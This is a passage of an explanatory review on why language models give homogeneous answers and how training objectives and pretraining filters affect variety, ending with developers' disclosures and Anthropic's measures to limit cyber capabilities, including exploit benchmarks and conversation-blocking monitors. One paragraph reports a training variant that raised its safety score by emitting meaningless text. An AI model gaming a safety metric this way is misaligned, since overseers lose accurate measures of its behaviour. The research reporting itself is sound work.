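That would do little harm if reward models scored answers differently only when people had a clear preference. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores agreed noticeably less with the human ratings for answers that people rated about equally. A reward model may therefore favour one of several equally good answers, and training would then make the others rare.

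### "Time is a river"

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn to converge during pretraining and that post-training only reveals or strengthens the tendency. They sampled answers to the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models after each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers' average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only modestly.

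Liu found almost no loss of variety in Tulu 3, but the two tests measured different things. Answers to an open-ended request can repeat an idea without sharing many letters, and Liu's measure would count them as different. Fortier and colleagues' result doesn't settle the question by itself, because the similarity could have come from supervised fine-tuning, which is part of post-training.

To find out, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general instructions and 30 examples of metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a ..." but did not cover the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model then wrote 100 metaphors for each topic. It clearly favoured one metaphor for every topic except hope, although none of the favoured metaphors had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

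The team then added one metaphor per topic to the fine-tuning data and trained again. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent. In another run, the added metaphors were all about food, such as time as a sandwich and language as a potluck dinner. The model produced none of these, even though the test prompt matched the wording of the training example, and it still described time as a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

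Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up shows that this is too strong, because the sandwich did take hold when the example appeared five to seven times. Pretraining sets the starting point, and enough later training can override it. The results don't require any special barrier against new images either. Suppose, for illustration, that each added example multiplies the odds of an image by 20. One example would raise an image from 30 per cent to 90 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. An image that started at 0.001 per cent would reach 0.02 per cent, which 100 samples would almost certainly miss, but after five examples it would reach 97 per cent.

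This matters for commercial models because their fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, so a cliché can appear many times, particularly if one or two models wrote all the answers. The experiment covered five topics and one model, so it can't show how much of a commercial chatbot's sameness was present before fine-tuning.

### Narrowing a base model with a prompt

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether base models converge without any fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B three kinds of prompt:

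- The plain prompt announced a metaphor about the topic and left the sentence unfinished.
- Another prompt put three well-known metaphors first, such as life as a journey.
- The assistant prompt was the plain one with a cheerful "Sure! Happy to help" in front.

With the plain prompt, Llama's metaphors for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. With the assistant prompt, 87 per cent of them were rivers. Time was a thief in 85 per cent of Olmo 3's answers and 76 per cent of Qwen3's. Metaphors for other topics narrowed less. Llama's most common image for language was a bridge, at 21 per cent, and Qwen3's for nostalgia was a ghost, at 16 per cent.

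A few words in a prompt can't give a model a new preference, so these base models must already have learned to associate helpful assistants with conventional answers. That fits the persona selection account, in which the assistant is one of many characters a model learns in pretraining. The examples in the prompt also affected the answers. Nature-themed metaphors shifted them towards images such as mist and seeds, and unusual examples made them moderately more varied.

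But a base model can still have been trained on chatbot-style text. Olmo 3's midtraining included sample instructions and answers, and recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because it had seen more such material. When a base model reads "Sure! Happy to help", it may predict what earlier post-trained models would write next. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common would help to separate the influence of chatbot text from that of clichés that human writers established.

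### Variety among good answers

The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because much of a base model's variety comes from uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. As an invented example, suppose a prompt is equally likely to come from a poem, a school worksheet, a comedy sketch or a physics lecture. Each kind of text has a different most likely metaphor, which the model uses 80 per cent of the time. Across many samples, each of these four metaphors appears only 20 per cent of the time, so the model looks inventive. If the prompt makes clear that the text is a worksheet, one metaphor appears 80 per cent of the time, although the model hasn't changed.

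Post-training permanently removes the same uncertainty, since the model is now always an assistant answering a user. Some of the variety lost this way was of little use, such as off-topic replies. The loss matters to a writer or researcher if it also leaves fewer different good answers.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether post-training reduces variety by removing mistakes or by narrowing the range of correct answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all of a model's answers, then among only the correct ones. If the base and post-trained models differ on the first measure but not the second, post-training has mostly removed mistakes. If they still differ on the second, post-training has reduced the variety of correct answers.

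| Task | Share of the lost variety that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions about format | 83% |
| School and competition maths | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

The low figure for HumanEval probably understates the loss, because in a separate comparison of program structure, the Think model's correct solutions were much more alike than the base model's. On GSM8K, the post-trained models lost some variety, but the base model's correct answers had little to begin with. The base model got about 8.5 of 16 attempts right, which amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. The post-trained models got about 15 right, which amounted to between 1.3 and 1.6.

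This method doesn't apply directly to fiction, which has no correct answers. On the story prompts, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to 6.9 effectively different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the post-trained models. A language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's, so they don't show that a model can have both variety and quality. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-trained models had more variety than base models when only high-quality answers counted.

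Wang and colleagues offer evidence that some of the base model's variety is useful. Their method, BACo, generates text by combining the outputs of a base model and its post-trained version. In one version, the post-trained model supplies function words such as "and" and "if", while the base model supplies other words where its predictions include many plausible continuations. The best version improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3 per cent over the strongest previous method that needed no retraining, and human raters favoured the results. This doesn't show that the useful variety survives in the post-trained model, because BACo needs both models to run.

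Together, the experiments suggest that pretraining largely determines which answers a model favours, and post-training determines how strongly it favours them. A developer who wants more variety could draw fine-tuning examples from more sources, as the Olmo 3 results suggest, or change the pretraining objective. Neither would necessarily make the answers original, since a varied set of answers can still consist of clichés.

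### The missing test of filtering

If pretraining determines which answers a model favours, removing text from the pretraining data could change those answers. No published study appears to have compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data on creative writing, or on how many different good answers they give to open-ended questions. Rios-Sialer, an independent researcher, argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) that AI safety should treat lost diversity as a central concern, and writes that making AI safe without making it homogenising "remains understudied".

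The nearest result comes from Korbak and colleagues. Filtering reduced the variety of words in their models' output to a degree, as conditional training did, but caused no collapse. The measure was the entropy of single words:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

Here p(w) is the fraction of words in the samples that are w. Shuffling the words of a story leaves H unchanged, so H can't show whether plots or ideas repeat. H can also fall just because a toxicity filter has removed swear words, as intended. The models were also very small and wrote without a prompt, so the test is weak evidence of how a modern model would respond to a request for a story.

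Other filtering studies, such as those by O'Brien et al. and Longpre et al., relied on benchmarks, loss and similar tests. A model could score the same on all of them and still write fewer kinds of story.

A model's loss should in principle rise if it becomes narrower, but averaging over ordinary text hides damage to rare styles. Suppose a kind of experimental poetry makes up 0.1 per cent of the test text, and filtering raises the loss on it by one nat. That cuts the typical probability of each correct token in the poetry by almost two-thirds, but raises the overall loss by only 0.001, which is too little to notice. If the developer has filtered the test text in the same way, the poetry may not appear in it.

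Quality filters may affect variety more than safety filters do, because they usually remove much more text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that removing duplicates and low-quality pages left one widely used collection with 2.1 per cent of the original web text. The strong biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, and few of those were likely to be fiction. A toxicity filter removes an amount somewhere between these two, but the text it removes can include novels.

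In a proper test, researchers would pretrain two models that differ only in the filter and give both the same post-training. They would then collect many answers to each creative prompt, have people judge which are good, and count the different ideas among those. They would need to do this before and after post-training, because a narrow set of fine-tuning examples could hide a difference between the base models. The prompts for the base models should make clear what kind of text is wanted, so that random continuations don't count as variety. The test should also include answers from human writers, to show how much similarity to expect when many people respond to the same prompt.

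## Can a different training objective make models more original?

A developer who wants more varied output can change the training objective as well as the training text. On small artificial tasks, training a model to predict several tokens at once produced up to five times as many new, valid outputs as next-token prediction. Starting each example with a random string also helped. The evidence on natural text is much weaker. Other new objectives reward the model for useful reasoning or for output that a stronger model approves of. They improve accuracy or safety, but the main experiments on them did not measure variety.

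*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that text sampled from models is less diverse than their training data, even though next-token prediction in principle teaches a model the full range of that data.

### Finding connections and constructing patterns

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu et al., 2025) argues that next-token prediction is short-sighted when a task requires planning ahead. One of its examples is the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

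It is hard to tell whether a pun is original when a model has read much of the internet. The team therefore designed four tasks with artificial symbols, in which a program can check every output. Two involve finding new connections between known facts, and two involve constructing new patterns that obey a rule:

- In sibling discovery, the model learns a network in which each "parent" has many "children". It has to name two children of the same parent and then the parent, as in the pun.
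- In triangle discovery, it has to name three points in a network that all connect to one another.
- In circle construction, it has to write a jumbled list of links that would form a closed loop if someone put them in order.
- Line construction is the same, except that the links form a chain with two ends.

The prompt never contains the network, so the model has to use connections it learned in training, much as a person making a pun uses words they already know.

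### Counting new outputs

The team's creativity score is

score = (number of different outputs that are valid and new) / (number of outputs)

An output is valid if it obeys the rule of the task and new if it was not in the training data. For an invented example, take a network of words with several meanings. "Pitch" connects to cricket, tar, music and sales, and "bark" connects to dog and tree. A model writes ten outputs:

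| Output | Times written | Assessment | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, tree, bark | 3 | Copied from the training data | 0 |
| dog, tar, pitch | 2 | Invalid, because "dog" has no link to "pitch" | 0 |
| cricket, tar, pitch | 3 | Valid and new, but written three times | 1 |
| music, sales, pitch | 1 | Valid and new | 1 |
| cricket, music, pitch | 1 | Valid and new | 1 |

The score is 3/10, whereas a test of correctness alone would give this model 8/10, because eight of its ten outputs are valid. Scores can be compared only when they are based on the same number of outputs, since even a very inventive model repeats itself more often as it writes more.

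### Why next-token prediction might miss the plan

The easiest way to produce "cricket, tar, pitch" is to choose "pitch" first and then pick two words connected to it. But in next-token training, the model is already given "cricket" and "tar" when it predicts "pitch", so it only needs to find the word that connects to both. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model learns this shortcut quickly, and that training on the last word then does nothing more to teach it to plan.

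The model must still predict "tar" after "cricket". Without a plan, it has to learn each pair of words that can occur in sequence. If there are m parents with n children each, planning requires learning about m · n connections, while learning pair by pair requires about m · n² pairs. With 5 parents and 500 children each, that is 2,500 connections compared with roughly 1.25 million pairs.

The team checked part of this argument by putting the parent first in the training examples. Next-token prediction then did better on sibling discovery, as expected, but still much worse than multi-token training on the original order, so word order can't be the whole explanation. In the other three tasks, no order would help, because every part of the output depends on all the others.

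The argument is about how much data a model needs. It doesn't show that a model trained on next-token prediction can never learn to plan, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Teacherless training removes the shortcut by hiding the earlier part of the answer. The two losses for an answer s are:

Next-token: L = −Σ ln p(sᵢ | prompt, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

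Teacherless: L = −Σ ln p(sᵢ | prompt, blanks)

With the second loss, the model has to predict "cricket", "tar" and "pitch" from the prompt alone, so it can't use the first two words to predict the third. Training used a mixture of the two losses. The finished model still writes one token at a time.

Diffusion models also predict many tokens together. During training, they learn to restore tokens hidden throughout a text. They write by starting with every token hidden and filling in the text over several steps. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) notes that the randomness in this process comes from the order in which the model fills in and revises the text, as well as from the choice of tokens.

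The third method, seed-conditioning, adds randomness at the input. Each training example starts with a random string unrelated to its content. To get a new output, the developer supplies a new string. A model that always picks the most probable token normally gives the same answer to the same prompt, but models trained this way gave different valid answers when the string changed.

| Model | Method | Effect on the creativity score |
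|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Teacherless, compared with next-token | Higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks |
| GPT-2 design, 86 million | Teacherless, compared with next-token | Much smaller gains, or none |
| Diffusion model, 90 million | Diffusion, compared with the 86-million-parameter next-token model | Higher on all four tasks, by up to five times |
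| Gemma, 2 billion | Random string, compared with temperature sampling alone | Much higher, since sampling alone scored close to zero |
| GPT-2 design, 86 million | Random string, compared with temperature sampling alone | Similar or higher, with a caveat for the discovery tasks |

Multi-token training helped mostly by making models copy less of their training data. The random strings made outputs more varied without reducing copying. The main comparisons of training objectives already used random strings, so the gains from teacherless training are in addition to those from the strings.

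When given random strings it had seen in training, a multi-token model reproduced the matching examples perfectly, but it seldom copied training examples when the string was new. This rules out the possibility that multi-token training had left the model with less capacity to memorise.

For the small model, random strings beat ordinary sampling on the discovery tasks only when a common default setting limited each step to the 50 most probable tokens. Vansh Bansal's independent reproduction of the experiments helped uncover this. The Gemma experiments didn't use this setting, so it doesn't explain their results.

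Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why meaningless strings help. They suggest it's easier for a model to settle on one plan at the start than to keep every possible plan open while it chooses each token. MANCELLE's control channel also fixes some choices before the model starts writing, but unlike these strings, its controls describe the content.

### From small networks to stories and research

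These experiments are much simpler than writing or research. A pun has to be funny as well as new, and a research idea has to be true and worth pursuing. The networks are tiny, and every new output follows the same rule as the training examples, whereas a new kind of story may break the rules that earlier stories followed. The Gemma experiments also fine-tuned a model already pretrained with next-token prediction, so they don't show what a different objective would do over a whole pretraining run.

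The team argues that minimal tasks are most useful for revealing failures, since a method that fails on them should also fail on harder ones. This argument is less convincing when the method fails because it had too little data. Commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens, including many texts that state a conclusion first and then support it, and they may learn to plan from those texts.

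The largest gains came on sibling and triangle discovery. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025), which uses the same four tasks, warns that models for these two risk overfitting and that this is less of a problem in the construction tasks. The near-fivefold gain for Gemma may therefore partly reflect how easy the two discovery datasets are to memorise.

The gains were much smaller on real news articles. Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to write summaries and compared five summaries of each article. At the same quality, the larger models with teacherless training wrote slightly more varied summaries on one of two datasets, and the difference was not always noticeable on the other. Smaller models showed no such gain. But a summary has to stick to its article, so this test leaves little room for originality.

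*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer to fiction, comparing 1,000 samples each from a next-token model and a diffusion model trained on simple children's stories. The diffusion model's word choice was only slightly more varied, but its stories varied much more in structure. The paper attributes this to the architecture, but the diffusion model's sampling settings included a higher starting temperature and a penalty for repetition, either of which could have increased variety.

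*Noise Your Prompt* (2026) describes another diffusion experiment, which added noise to the prompt while training small models. This improved accuracy and variety on puzzles and the quality of short summaries, but not the quality of open-ended dialogue. Success on puzzles therefore may not carry over to conversation.

Tests on ordinary language models give more support to randomness at the input, although it was added after training. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares varying the prefix of an answer with raising the sampling temperature. With 8 to 32 attempts per problem, varying the prefix more often produced at least one correct answer, and it reduced single-attempt accuracy less. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

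In *Moir* (2026), a post-trained version of OLMo 2 7B wrote without a prompt, and more than 52 per cent of its texts began with the same chat marker. When the model was given a single random token to start from, no first token appeared in more than 0.66 per cent of texts. This makes the openings more varied, but a random opening word is little use to someone who has asked for a poem about hope. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) and *Gacha Decoding* (2026) include prompts that work better for such requests. They give an already trained model a random string and tell it to base its choices on the string. Unlike seed-conditioning, this needs no special training.

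### Rewarding reasoning that improves a prediction

Other researchers have changed the objective to improve reasoning. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe a method from Nvidia in which a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The reward for a piece of reasoning c is

r = ln p(xₜ | earlier text, c) − ln p̄(xₜ | earlier text)

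Here xₜ is the token that actually comes next, and p̄ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the reasoning. Suppose a chemistry text gives two masses and is about to state their total. The copy gives the correct number a probability of 0.2. If the model adds the masses first and gives the correct number a probability of 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If it adds them incorrectly and the probability falls to 0.05, the reward is about −1.39.

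Hatamizadeh and colleagues used this method as the last phase of pretraining, on models already trained to predict the next token. They chose one random token in each document, because writing reasoning before every token would take a lot of compute. The model writes 16 pieces of reasoning before the chosen token, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The right answer is already in the document, so nobody has to grade the reasoning, and the method works on web pages as well as maths problems.

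The table gives the paper's average scores across eight maths and science benchmarks for the Qwen3 models and seven for the Nemotron models. The second row is a control that continued training with next-token prediction on the same text.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, original | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, more next-token prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
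| Qwen3 1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B, original | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The reported gain of 19 per cent is relative, with the average rising 5.7 points from 30.3 to 36.0. The paper's averages count the science tests twice, once for each way of generating answers, and those for Qwen3 seem to divide the sum of five maths scores by six. If each of the eight benchmarks counts once, the original model averages 31.2, the control 35.1 and RLP 38.7. RLP's gain is then 24 per cent over the original model but only 10 per cent over the control, compared with the paper's 17 per cent. Most of the advantage over the control is in science, partly because the extra next-token training lowered the control's MMLU score from 50 to 42.

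RLP uses far more computation per document than next-token prediction. In a separate test with equal computation, the control trained on 35 times as much text and still averaged 38.0, compared with 43.4 for RLP, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

For the 12-billion-parameter model, RLP's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both versions had the same post-training. When the team sampled answers to the science questions instead of taking the most probable ones, the original model was slightly ahead (66.9 against 64.8). With RLP, a model may partly learn early what it would learn in post-training anyway. RLP also lowered the larger model's score on one set of competition problems from 70.6 to 57.2, though post-training more than reversed the loss.

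### Does better reasoning bring more variety?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues' main results are all accuracy scores, so they don't show whether RLP makes output more or less varied. One clue is that the reward is highest on average when the reasoning brings the model's predictions closest to the range of continuations that people write. The reward therefore doesn't favour clichés beyond their frequency in the text.

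But it also discourages the kind of random plan that Nagarajan and colleagues consider useful. Suppose a story is equally likely to end with a wedding or a funeral, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. In its reasoning, it picks one ending at random and raises that ending's probability to 0.9. The average reward is

½ · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −0.51

Reasoning that leaves both endings open has a reward of 0, so training favours it. Picking an ending and building towards it is a sensible way to write a story, but a model that does this here loses reward whenever the human author picked the other ending.

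A related method offers some evidence on variety. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model reason and then write the next sentence, and rewarded it if another model judged the meaning to match the original. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning on maths. With the extra stage, the share of problems from the 2024 AIME competition solved in one attempt rose from 27.6 to 29.9 per cent, and the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 49.8 to 53.5 per cent. The larger gain with eight attempts suggests that the model hadn't settled on a few fixed approaches. But on an easier competition, the share solved in one attempt rose from 76.3 to 79.7 per cent while the share solved in eight fell from 94.3 to 93.5 per cent. Success in several attempts is also only an indirect measure of variety, because a more accurate model does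 better on it too.

The effect on originality may depend on whether training rewards good answers or penalises bad ones. Suppose a model uses one correct method 40 per cent of the time, another correct method 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong method the other 50 per cent. Rewarding the first method can reduce the probability of the second as well as that of the wrong one. If training instead halves the probability of the wrong method and divides the freed 25 percentage points between the correct methods in proportion to their original probabilities, they rise to 60 and 15 per cent.

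Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, trained a model on maths problems using a method that hides the question when it updates the model. Reinforcing the model's own correct solutions eventually made it worse. Penalising wrong solutions made the model reconsider its steps more often. After a further stage of ordinary reinforcement learning, this model solved more problems over repeated attempts than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning throughout. Although the paper refers to a "pre-train space", the team worked with an existing model and 7,500 maths problems, so the result may not carry over to pretraining on web text.

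Karouzos and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3 showed that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety much, but it didn't improve that model's stories either. Better reasoning might help a writer keep a complicated plot consistent, but none of these rewards depends on having more than one good plot.

### A stronger model as editor and judge

Self-Improving Pretraining, a method from Meta, builds a judgment of text quality into the training objective. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) divide documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A stronger, fully trained model can rewrite those tokens, and it also judges several candidate continuations, which can include the original text, the rewrite and up to 16 attempts by the model in training. In the main version, training makes the best candidate more likely and the worst less likely.

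The method leaves an unsafe opening unchanged, so the model learns to continue safely from abusive or dangerous text. It could not learn this if a filter had removed the whole document.

The team continued pretraining three versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different objective. The general score is an average over eight benchmarks, and the original model scored 47.6. The last column shows how often a judge preferred each new model's continuation of ordinary text to the original model's.

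| Goal | Score on that goal, original model | Score after training | General benchmarks | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 76.9 | 91.1 | 49.1 | 73.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 84.0% |
| Quality | 50.1 (coherence) | 87.9 (coherence) | 50.8 | 86.3% |

General ability rose slightly in every version, although MMLU scores stayed close to chance. Safety improved more on continuations of unsafe web text, where the score rose from 68.0 to 93.4, than on a set of directly harmful requests, where it rose from 39.5 to 49.0. Improving either safety or factual accuracy did not improve the other, so a developer has to reward each goal separately.

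Training the same model from scratch gave a safety score of 85.2 with ordinary pretraining and 96.7 with rewritten text. Adding a judge and the model's own attempts raised the score only to 97.5. The judge contributed much more to quality. Compared with the original Llama, the model trained only on rewrites wrote the better continuation of ordinary text 1.6 per cent of the time, and the model trained with a judge did so 32.4 per cent of the time. Rewriting may therefore be enough if safety is the only goal, and it takes much less compute. Comparing 16 attempts with one another takes 120 pairwise judgements for each piece of text, and a shortcut that used fewer comparisons gave worse results.

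A safety score needs to be read alongside a measure of quality. In one failed variant, the team trained the model on its own single attempts without a judge, and the model's safety score rose to 99.5 because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols.

### The taste of one judge

The same model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, judged the candidates during the quality and accuracy training and then scored the results. A model trained using one judge should do well when the same judge scores it. The team also tried a fine-tuned Llama model as the training judge, while GPT-OSS still did the final scoring. With eight attempts per text, continuations from the model trained with the Llama judge won 72.1 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for the model trained with GPT-OSS. Much of the improvement carries over between judges. The 12-point difference may mean that GPT-OSS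 is a better judge, or that it is biased towards certain kinds of text in both training and scoring.

A consistent taste could narrow the output quickly. Suppose a model describes time as a river in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the judge always prefers that image. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts contains it is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The river would then win more than half of the comparisons, and each win would make it more common. The quality judge's instructions put coherence first, then factual accuracy and general quality, and don't mention originality. The judge also compares only two continuations at a time, so it can't detect that the model has used the same image in a thousand other documents.

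Under the instructions for factual accuracy, the judge is more lenient with fiction and allows strange but plausible events. But it must still treat minor invented terms and creative liberties as possible errors, which earn half the reward. A made-up word in a fantasy story could therefore lower the model's reward as much as a doubtful date in a history essay.

Human writing also loses influence as training goes on. In the versions that included the original text or a rewrite among the candidates, the judge chose the model's own attempts more often as they improved. The method therefore pulls the model towards the variety of human text less and less, whereas next-token prediction does so throughout training. The team tested its models only on the most probable continuation of each prompt, so the results can't show whether ten continuations of the same prompt would have differed from one another.

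Tan and colleagues at Meta acknowledge that a film script may need threatening dialogue, and suggest training with control tokens, like Korbak and colleagues' markers, that switch safe writing on or off. This would help a screenwriter who needs a convincing villain, but it would not make villains more varied if a single judge had chosen how they all speak.

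## What do developers filter today, and who should decide?

Companies that release large models filter their training text, but they publish too little for outsiders to judge the results. They name a few methods or kinds of content, but seldom report how much text the filters removed, how often the filters were wrong or what the finished model lost. Filtering also determines what millions of users can learn from a model, so some researchers worry that censors could use the same tools.

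### What developers disclose

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicate text, sensitive personal information and "not safe for work" content. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models, so it apparently did not filter Beam's pretraining data specifically for weapons content.

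Reflection describes this safety filtering in one paragraph of its report, without giving amounts, error rates or a comparison with an unfiltered model. It measured the effects of post-training in much more detail. In its own safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. The report has no similar figures for the downsides of filtering sexual content. The word list used to filter C4 discarded pages on medicine and law, and the report doesn't show whether Reflection's filter made similar mistakes.

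Beam kept its general knowledge of biology. It scored 48.5 per cent on a test of routine molecular biology, where 33 per cent beats the median expert. The test covers ordinary laboratory knowledge, so the result doesn't show that Beam could help anyone make a weapon.

Anthropic discloses less about its filters. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The company used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and repeated them on its Transparency Hub in October 2026 for three newer models. "Classification" could refer to a filter for weapons research, spam or pornography. Chen and colleagues tested a weapons filter at Anthropic in 2025, but these descriptions don't reveal whether the company uses it in released models.

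If Anthropic does filter its pretraining data, it doesn't rely on the filter to keep dangerous knowledge out. It assumes, as a precaution and not as a finding about each model, that Opus 5 and the three newer models, including the small Haiku 5.5, could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. To prevent such help, the company relies on protections such as software that blocks dangerous conversations.

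A study by Wallace and colleagues provides some evidence that one form of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). In the controlled experiments on biological knowledge, by contrast, filtering removed between a third and most of what the tests could detect.

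The filter might have removed too little text or missed many hazardous documents, or a more capable model might have needed fewer of them. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, but they can't make precise comparisons because model cards often omit how much data developers filtered and how much computation they used to do it. The question is pressing for open-weight models because developers can't recall them once they are released. The larger gpt-oss model had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

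Developers could publish more about their filters without releasing the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues reported the share of documents each filter removed, the filter's precision and recall on a labelled test set, and scores for models trained with and without filtering. A company couldn't easily afford to train its largest model twice for that last comparison, but it could run the comparison on a small model.

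### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering. The evidence is less favourable for general tendencies, such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, and for niche scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between broad domains and narrower behaviours.

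O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, that a model can pick up general tendencies almost anywhere, doesn't apply to niche topics. But if a developer removes the papers on one laboratory technique and keeps the rest of the field, a model may be able to use closely related papers to work out some of what was removed. Removing the whole field prevents this, but makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

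Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one. Their example is computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Anthropic's recent models provide some evidence on this, though not from a pretraining filter.

### Holding back hacking ability in Claude

When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them more than its others. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what method it used, at what stage of training, or whether it worked. It did say that the model's cyber abilities were less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had released only to selected partners.

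That comparison can't show whether the effort succeeded, because Opus 4.7 may just be weaker overall. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, it scored 73.1 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent. But it also trailed on SWE-bench Pro, a set of ordinary software engineering tasks, where The Decoder reports 64.3 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 77.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. To measure a differential reduction, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the effort, and its announcement includes no such comparison.

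The effort doesn't seem to have prevented progress in programming, since Opus 4.7's predecessor scored 53.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Bathgate suggests in *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities* that the approach, if it works, could lead to a range of specialised models that fall behind on other tasks.

Anthropic intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July, on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. This differs from filtering the pretraining text, because a model that never practices breaking into software can still read about it there. Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed security papers or discussions of hacking from that text.

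Anthropic tested the models with their safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: share of attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
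| CyScenarioBench: share of multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The first two columns are the most informative, because Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both models. Hacking ability still rose steeply, which Anthropic attributes to general improvement. Avoiding targeted training may slow the growth of a dangerous ability, but it evidently can't stop that growth while the model improves at everything else.

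Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. Finding flaws is part of ordinary programming, so a good programmer may learn to do it without special practice. Writing a working exploit is a more specialised skill. If so, a developer has a better chance of keeping a model from learning to exploit flaws than from learning to find them. But the two models differ in other ways, and the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the missing training.

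The gap also narrowed in outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network, where no model has completed the full attack, its best attempt got one step further than any earlier model's, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack a small company's poorly secured network once it had gained access.

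Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training did no obvious damage to its programming ability. Anthropic reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult software engineering, and surpassed every other model. A small loss is still possible, since Anthropic didn't publish results for a version trained on cyber tasks.

Because Opus 5 still has these abilities, Anthropic limits their use with software outside the model. One program examines the model's internal activity and sends suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Users may search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps programmers fix them, but the safeguards block exploit writing and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Security researchers can apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's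 Cyber Verification Program. These safeguards give different users different abilities, much as removable modules would, but they work only while Anthropic keeps control of the model's parameters.

### How a safety filter could serve a censor

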